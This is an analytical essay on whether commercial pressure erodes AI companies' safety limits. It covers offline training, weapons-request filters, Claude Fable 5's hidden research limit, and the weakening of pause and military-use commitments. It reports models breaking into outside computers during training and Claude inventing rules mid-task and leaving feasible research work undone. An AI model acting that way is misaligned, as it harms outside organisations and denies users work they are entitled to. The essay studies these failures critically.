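On the face of it, this is what the usefulness argument says should not happen. Two rivals that compete for the same customers each took on an expensive limit, without a law and without a binding agreement between them. Anthropic had dropped a broader promise to pause development earlier the same year, so it wasn't a company that kept its restrictions regardless of the price. It also had an excuse to reconnect its evaluations early. When it tried its new blocking tools on the incidents it had found, they stopped all of them, and it kept the cut anyway. (Passing a test on known cases is weak evidence about new ones, so this was also the sensible thing to do.)

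The explanation is probably that the second premise, that someone able to drop the restriction gains by doing so, did not hold in the autumn of 2026. In the earlier calculation about human review, a firm dropped a worthwhile safeguard because its customers bore most of the loss from failures. But when a model breaks into another company's computers during training, the developer has no sales revenue to offset the damage, and it can expect lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. The limits themselves are not the only evidence that developers fear this. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to UA.News, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Developers also have to worry about models breaking into the developers' own systems.

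A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that fear fades. If a year passes without another break-in, managers will still see the drawbacks of isolation every week, while the danger will seem remote. The tendency reading allows for this delay. On the strict reading, however, the fear must fade before the companies come to regard offline training as normal. OpenAI has been making offline training part of a procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It has since made red-teaming of the barriers part of the evidence it uses to decide whether training may proceed. Dropping the limit would mean rewriting that procedure, which is harder than changing a setting.

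Competition threatens these limits more than forgetfulness does. Adler's doubt was about a company acting alone, but two companies are still not the whole industry. If a third developer trained on the live web and its agents turned out clearly better, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to choose between keeping their limits and keeping their customers. Anthropic seems to share this concern. In August it distinguished pacing within one company from pacing across the field, and called for a lawful and verifiable way for developers to coordinate the second.

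The strongest objection to calling this a counterexample is that the limits don't confine anything people are paying to use. The old proposal was to keep a finished AI in a box and give only a few gatekeepers access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep a model in the box while they build or test it, then sell access to it outside. This shows that developers will restrict their own research when it endangers outsiders, but it is weak evidence of whether they would isolate a profitable product. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that question, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and described the delay as taking more time to meet its standards.

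It is also too early to learn much from how long the limits have lasted. OpenAI's had lasted at least 59 days by 18 November, but even a restriction with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year has about a 92% chance of lasting that long. Half of such restrictions would be gone by early February 2028, so the survival of OpenAI's limits will become informative only around then, and only if offline training still has disadvantages.

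A rival's success with live training would be the most informative event. If OpenAI or Anthropic then restored access without publishing evidence that its safeguards had improved, usefulness pressure would be the best explanation, and the limit should count as "dropped". If they kept the limit for a year or more while losing customers, that would be strong evidence against the selection route. If they restored access after outside evaluators such as METR had tried and failed to get models past the monitoring, the limit would have served its purpose, and its end wouldn't support the argument.

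The limits may also weaken through exceptions without formally ending. In its August guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that some hacking tests may need the internet, and proposed to work out with its partners whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that exceeded its instructions. If such exceptions become common, it will matter whether Anthropic grants them because the partners can stop such a model or because a test is hard to run offline.

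## Refusals of dangerous requests

The filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons are among the best-documented limits on released AI products. Anthropic put them on its strongest public model in May 2025 and still uses them. Its researchers have also published how much computing power the filters take and how many requests they block, so we have data on how much they reduce usefulness, whereas for offline training we have to guess.

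### How a filter decides what to block

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds two classifiers to a chatbot. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it and estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the software stops the answer.

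The researchers trained both classifiers from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. The rules permit some subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many requests and answers of both kinds, and the classifiers learned from them. The permitted examples help keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

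In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of attempts to get past the safeguards when it had the classifiers, and 14% when it didn't. But no threshold perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and because dangerous requests are rare, most of what a filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.05% of the rest. It then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, roughly 98% of everything it blocks. A weapons filter therefore reduces an AI system's usefulness almost entirely for people who don't want weapons.

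### How the cost fell

Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Claude and raised the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, from a month-long trial on real traffic. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about every two weeks at the first rate and every 100 days at the second.

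The newer system saves computing power by checking traffic in two stages. The first test covers all traffic and adds very little computation, because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made while writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a closer check. The whole system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation still added about 23.7% to the chatbot's computing, the new one adds less than 1%.

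The two refusal rates are not quite comparable. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older type themselves, it refused 0.073% of requests, so much of the improvement probably came before the redesign. Paid testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often in the new system as in the old one, but the new system's rate is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, which gains if customers believe its filters are effective and cheap to run.

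Even with those reservations, this restriction became much less of a burden while Anthropic kept it in place. The stored web similarly reduced the burden of offline training. But refusals can vary widely between users even when they average one in 2,000 requests. A biologist may see several a week while a novelist sees none, and the biologist will complain or look for another product.

### From weapons questions to most of biology

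Anthropic introduced the filters when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, a stricter set of safeguards in the company's safety policy. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these measures, and described the step as a precaution. At that stage the filters covered only a narrow set of questions.

Refusals became much broader in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. This model is the same underlying system as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a few weapons-related questions was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and well-resourced groups might use them for very risky research. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized software at predicting how genetic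 changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill could help patients, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with requests about hacking and with suspected distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Users see a notice when this happens. Anthropic said the filters were stricter than it would have liked because it wanted to release the model quickly, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the older model the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer.

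The filters made Fable 5 less useful than an unfiltered version, but they gave Anthropic a product it could sell to everyone. In April, it had refused to release an earlier model of this class to the public because of its hacking skills. If Anthropic would have to withdraw Fable 5 without the filters, it gains nothing by dropping them, and the second premise of the usefulness argument fails.

Five months later Anthropic had narrowed the filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, engineers mostly removed mistaken blocks, and the filters now hinder legitimate users less without protecting less.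 To confirm this, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version lets through, which a count of blocks doesn't show.

Anthropic also relieves the pressure by making exceptions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos, and says Anthropic recently expanded both application programmes. Claude Enterprise subscribers can use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without going through the cybersecurity programme. The customers who would gain most from an unfiltered model can therefore get one while the filters stay in place for everyone else. If Anthropic keeps admitting more of them, though, the filters could eventually apply mainly to people who have no use for the blocked abilities.

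Anthropic has already partly relaxed a related rule about customers' data. In June, it required all business customers of these models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. By November, it was testing a substitute with firms including Salesforce and Stripe, in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Help Net Security reports that eligible customers can use the models with no data retention until they adopt the substitute.

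OpenAI faced the same choice over hacking with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios reported that day that OpenAI had limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. When the release began two days later, OpenAI planned to admit more users and loosen the filters through its Daybreak programme. The limit on hacking will probably face more usefulness pressure than a limit on weapons questions, because companies pay security professionals to break into their systems, while hardly any customers have a legitimate need for a nerve agent.

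By November 2026 the weapons filters had been in force for about 18 months, too short a time to learn much about how long they will last. It is more impressive that Anthropic widened the filters when its models improved, even though it expected customers to be frustrated.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing their training process or the chips they run on. Users still got an answer, but Anthropic had deliberately made it worse. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic stopped hiding the limit within two days.

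Anthropic disclosed the covert capability limits on page 13 of the 319-page technical document released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the practice "appalling". Former Anthropic staff also criticised it. Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

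Reports differ on what Anthropic did next. Infobae writes that the company withdrew the measures on 10 June, while the headline of Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, could mean that Anthropic had either removed the limit or changed it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's clearer announcement that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic stopped secretly weakening the answers but continued to restrict the same kind of request, so the hidden limit counts as "replaced" under the scoring rule. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wished that Anthropic had dropped this category of refusals altogether.

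Anthropic warned Goldman that the new, visible limit might block more harmless requests than the hidden one it replaced. The company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weak points, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden version affected about 0.03% of traffic, and *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) adds that this traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

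This fits the usefulness argument badly. A limit on 0.03% of traffic changed within two days, while filters that affected up to 5% of sessions stayed. The critics were angry mainly because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. The visible limit is also less of a burden for the few researchers concerned, since a person who sees a notice can at least take the question elsewhere. But the complaint was about honesty rather than lost performance, so this episode is not a case of a restriction being defeated because it made the model less useful.

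Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep this restriction, since its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It had the same reason to keep the filter against distillation. When a limit on customers also holds back rivals, a company's decision to keep it is weak evidence about whether the company will give up revenue for safety.

In November 2026 Anthropic limited the abilities themselves. While training Fable 5.2, it held back progress in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, including improving the design of language models. It said that the model performed about as well in these areas as Claude Opus 5.5, its September model, and that ordinary programming had not suffered. This time it announced the limit when it released the model.

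Users soon accused Claude of sabotage again. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, said Claude undermined AI research at every stage and that he had built a tool to keep his work away from it. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this and blamed excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and then follows them too strictly. He said Opus 5.5 did the same, although Anthropic had not limited its training in this way.

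In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of moderately difficult sessions on open research questions, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work undone in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show whether the training limit contributed. Drew Breunig, another founder, objected that asking a chatbot to explain itself proves nothing, since it will nearly always apologize. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. The two days of hidden limits in June had made Anthropic's denial in November harder to believe.

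### Stricter rules for teenagers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules on what ChatGPT may tell teenagers about weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems even when a question shows no sign of violent intent. Teenagers can still ask for help preventing violence or finding support. For users of all ages, OpenAI is tightening limits on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks and on comparisons that could add to an attacker's notoriety.

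OpenAI knows that many of the questions it now blocks are harmless, such as one from a sixteen-year-old who hunts with her parents. She would presumably prefer the old rule, but OpenAI has to consider parents, courts and the police as well as its users.

Lawsuits had already given OpenAI reason to adopt new rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized because the company had not alerted police to alarming chats connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The shooting explains the new rules more directly, since the Raine case did not concern weapons, but both showed OpenAI what it could lose by doing too little.

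OpenAI had been moving in the opposite direction on sexual content. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. The company then postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. There was clearly demand, because the rival developer xAI had been offering a flirtatious companion character since the previous summer. Users disliked OpenAI's restriction, a competitor did not have it and OpenAI had publicly promised to drop it, yet the company kept it past the promised date. Erotica is a different kind of danger from a nerve agent, but all the incentives that the usefulness argument relies on were present.

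Four of these limits have a long enough record to score:

| Limit | Dates | Known cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters for biological and chemical weapons | May 2025 to at least November 2026 | 0.05% of requests in the January 2026 version | kept |
| Fable's wider filters for biology and hacking | June 2026 to at least November 2026 | under 5% of sessions at launch | weakened |
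| Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research | 9 to 10 June 2026 | about 0.03% of traffic | replaced |
| OpenAI's ban on erotica in ChatGPT | in force before October 2025, to at least March 2026 | no figure | kept |

### One company or the whole market

Each of these records concerns a single company, so a defender of the usefulness argument can accept them all and reply that people who want an unrestricted model will buy one from someone else.

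AI models with many of the usual safeguards removed are already on sale. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration, which advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026 it launched such a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which means that anyone can download and alter it. Abliteration markets its version for hacking and security tests that other models refuse. A spokesperson said that it still won't write about child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

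Wright thinks the start-up is aiming at developers annoyed by overcautious filters, especially those on Fable 5. If so, its choice of market is good independent evidence of usefulness pressure. Little counteracts that pressure. No federal rule in the United States requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open models.

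The more suppliers there are, the harder it is for a restriction to hold everywhere. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of offering a model without the restriction, independently of the others. With 5 suppliers, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 50 suppliers, it is about 92%. If a supplier publishes the model's files, it can't recall the copies if it later changes its mind.

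This argument requires only that one competent supplier disagree with Anthropic. It holds even if the choice and selection routes both fail at the large companies, and Anthropic keeps both its policy and its customers. One such supplier seriously weakens a restriction meant to stop a few determined people from making a weapon, because they need only one source.

As with tool AI, however, nobody had imposed the limit on the whole market, so this doesn't count as a restriction that the market dropped.

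The large companies' filters are also still useful. A buyer of Abliteration's model gets at most the abilities of GLM-5.3, and Anthropic has broader filters because it thinks its own models can do more dangerous things. If open models take a year to catch up with an ability, the filters can keep it from the general public for about a year, which gives governments and laboratories time to prepare. Distillation could shorten the delay, because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, and that its current protections reduced the data collected by 90–99%. How long a weapons filter protects the public therefore depends on how far its developer is ahead of the best open model and how long the developer keeps the filter.

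## Company limits on military use and promises to pause

A company can make a promise when keeping it requires almost no sacrifice, then find a few years later that it blocks large contracts or delays a release. This has happened to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with promises about military work or pausing development. No law enforced these promises, and the companies could change them by editing a web page. Their record therefore gives a fair idea of what usefulness pressure does when a firm's own principles and reputation are the main restraints on it.

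### The end of two bans on military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI then removed the words "military and warfare". The new policy still prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, so an army could now use ChatGPT to process orders for supplies but not to design a missile.

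OpenAI first said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer. Within days, a spokesperson added that the company wanted to do some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. According to Verdict, OpenAI had not been sure that its old ban on "military" uses allowed this. The later explanation fits the usefulness argument because it describes a rule that hindered work the company wanted to do.

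Some evidence of demand also predates the change. In 2023 a Pentagon official told a conference how much language models could do for the department. The Intercept found signs that American military staff were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, and noted that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was a major defence contractor.

A change of leadership might explain OpenAI's decision. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after which most of the directors left, including those most likely to object to the new policy. The policy appeared seven weeks later, though the two events may be unrelated. A change of government can't explain the decision, because Joe Biden was president before and after it.

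Google's pledge grew out of employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles included a list of "Applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that break international law. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January 2025.

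Google deleted its list of four things it would not do on 4 February 2025. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the new text, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The pledge counts as dropped rather than replaced because the new text doesn't forbid any particular weapon.

Google's stated reason was competition between countries. It cited a "complex geopolitical landscape", as Weatherbed reported, and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google also had commercial rivals. According to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, the pledge had set the company apart from Amazon and Microsoft. But it had not shut Google out of military business. In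 December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The pledge can only have kept Google from the part of such work that involved weapons or surveillance, and Google has not said how much that part was worth.

There are at least two other explanations for the change. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that it came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and Google may have expected the new government to welcome it. Protesting employees had also lost power inside the company. They won in 2018, but in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with Israel.

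The second explanation supports the usefulness argument more than it weakens it. Staff anger had kept the pledge in place, and that anger faded while the military's interest in AI grew. This is the best example so far of the premise that no opposing force lasts, although this one lasted more than six years.

### What is left of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic summarized this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

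Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay remains in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
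- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If a rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

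Neither promise applies if several developers are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is plausible. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic can still choose to pause when it has no obligation to, and in November 2026 it postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

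Anthropic's reason for the change is close to the selection route. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. But it admits that this had not yet happened. Anthropic had not lost customers by pausing, but changed the promise because it expected keeping it to become too expensive.

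Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adds reasons that have less to do with rivals: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for any one company to build. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Yet under the old policy, an impossible requirement would have been a reason to stop, so the circumstances that led Anthropic to withdraw the promise were those in which it would have restricted the company most.

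Anthropic kept the less burdensome part. It had introduced its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it still promises to maintain or improve them whatever others do. The statistical reading predicts this, but this is only one comparison within one company.

A change of government works through competition here, so it is not really a separate explanation. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would have removed Anthropic's reason for refusing to pause alone. Anthropic had hoped for such laws when it wrote the first version, but by 2026 it no longer expected them soon.

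Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2011 and later joined Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always said it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also grants that people could easily think Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably. If he is right about the wording, the old promise was weaker than its admirers believed, and the new version states its conditions plainly. Even so, the earlier policy required Anthropic to pause unless it first rewrote the policy, and the new one drops that requirement. It still promises a delay in two situations, so the limit counts as "weakened".

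### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar condition to its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in areas such as hacking or biology. OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer releases a model at that level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

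This clause makes the selection route part of company policy. A developer that leaves out a safeguard wins customers, and the clause then lets OpenAI leave it out too. The clause is partly reasonable, however. The invented filter in the earlier example stopped 95 dangerous requests and blocked about 5,000 harmless ones. If 90 of the 95 people who made the dangerous requests can get equally good help from a rival's model, the filter keeps only five from getting it and still blocks about 5,000 harmless requests.

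The clause is weak because each developer judges its own contribution to overall risk separately. Suppose ten developers adopt the same clause, and each finds that relaxing its safeguards would add 1% to the overall risk. Each could call this too small to matter, but together they would add about 10%. Requiring OpenAI to stay stricter than the rival doesn't prevent this, because the least careful developer's safeguards determine how far everyone else may relax theirs.

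OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's remaining promises also put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's promise to match its rivals applies only once it has strong evidence that they are all careful. Developers publish little about how well their safeguards work, so the evidence will often be too poor to release OpenAI from its requirements or to hold Anthropic to its promise.

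The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such exception. Under the scoring rule, the requirements count as "weakened" in April 2025, though only on paper until OpenAI uses the clause. OpenAI must announce when it uses the clause, so outsiders should at least be able to date its use.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it refused to drop two other limits under much greater pressure.

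The main record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer, so Anthropic had not yet lost the business because of its two limits.

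In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th.

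Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but would not give a supplier a veto over the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that his spokesman had said the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits ruled out almost nothing the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was about who should set them.

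Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits that the California court found in dispute.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

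### The price of refusing

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they stood in full, would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own estimates, and the court blocked the measures on 26 March, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

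The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and a loss of $2 billion would have been twenty times that. Most of the loss Anthropic feared therefore came from the government's penalties rather than from losing the agreement. The penalties extended to companies that used Claude only for non-military work. Anthropic held out against both the penalties and ordinary usefulness pressure, which would have been much weaker by itself.

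Dropping the limits would also have harmed Anthropic. The company told the court that doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Companies have an incentive to say such things in lawsuits, but a developer that attracts staff and customers through its reputation for safety does risk losing some of them if it gives in.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief*. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". But Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in principles published in July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts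 rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

Whether OpenAI's bans are as strict as Anthropic's depends on how those contracts define the terms and who decides whether a use breaks them. If the bans are as strict, the Pentagon's objection can't have been to the limits themselves. If they are looser, OpenAI won the business partly by asking for weaker limits, as the selection route predicts.

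### Two courts, two causes

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, and that the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in force.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the designation under the other law, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. In April all three judges, including the one who later dissented, had called the refusal the "impetus" in a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*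 (2026).

The Washington majority also found the Pentagon's fear of unreliable software reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits or see how the military used Claude. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon choosing to honour its contract.

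The Washington court described a customer that would not tolerate a restriction, while Lin described mainly a government that would not tolerate criticism, which would make the case weaker evidence about usefulness pressure. Either way, the Pentagon had changed its policy while the limits stayed the same. Hegseth's order of January 2026, together with the plan to use Claude much more widely, is a more likely cause than a change of government alone, because the same administration had signed the July 2025 agreement with the limits in place.

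The Washington ruling leaves one designation in force, while the California court has permanently blocked the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it.

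The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the last stage of moving classified work off Claude, and in November Michael said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Other parts of the government still want Claude. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that vetted public-sector security teams can now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud to look for software flaws.

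### Why Anthropic kept one promise and weakened another

| Limit | Dates | Main stated reason for the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general ban on military use | until 10 January 2024 | clarity, then national security projects | weakened |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | 2018 to 4 February 2025 | competition between countries | dropped |
| OpenAI's required safeguards | December 2023 to April 2025 | a careless rival makes them less effective | weakened, on paper |
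| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 to 24 February 2026 | rivals might not pause | weakened |
| Anthropic's two military limits | 2024 to at least November 2026 | none | kept |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day that Hegseth met Amodei, but the timing may be a coincidence. The policy covers catastrophic risks, while military terms are in a separate usage policy, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days after the meeting.

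One possible explanation is that the two promises have different purposes. Anthropic promised to pause in order to reduce the danger to everyone, and a pause does little to reduce it if competitors carry on. It refused to let Claude choose whom to kill because it did not want to be responsible for the result, and that reason holds even if the Pentagon buys the same service from someone else. If so, companies under competitive pressure should be more likely to keep promises about their own conduct than promises meant to reduce a shared danger. But Google dropped its pledge, which was also about its own conduct.

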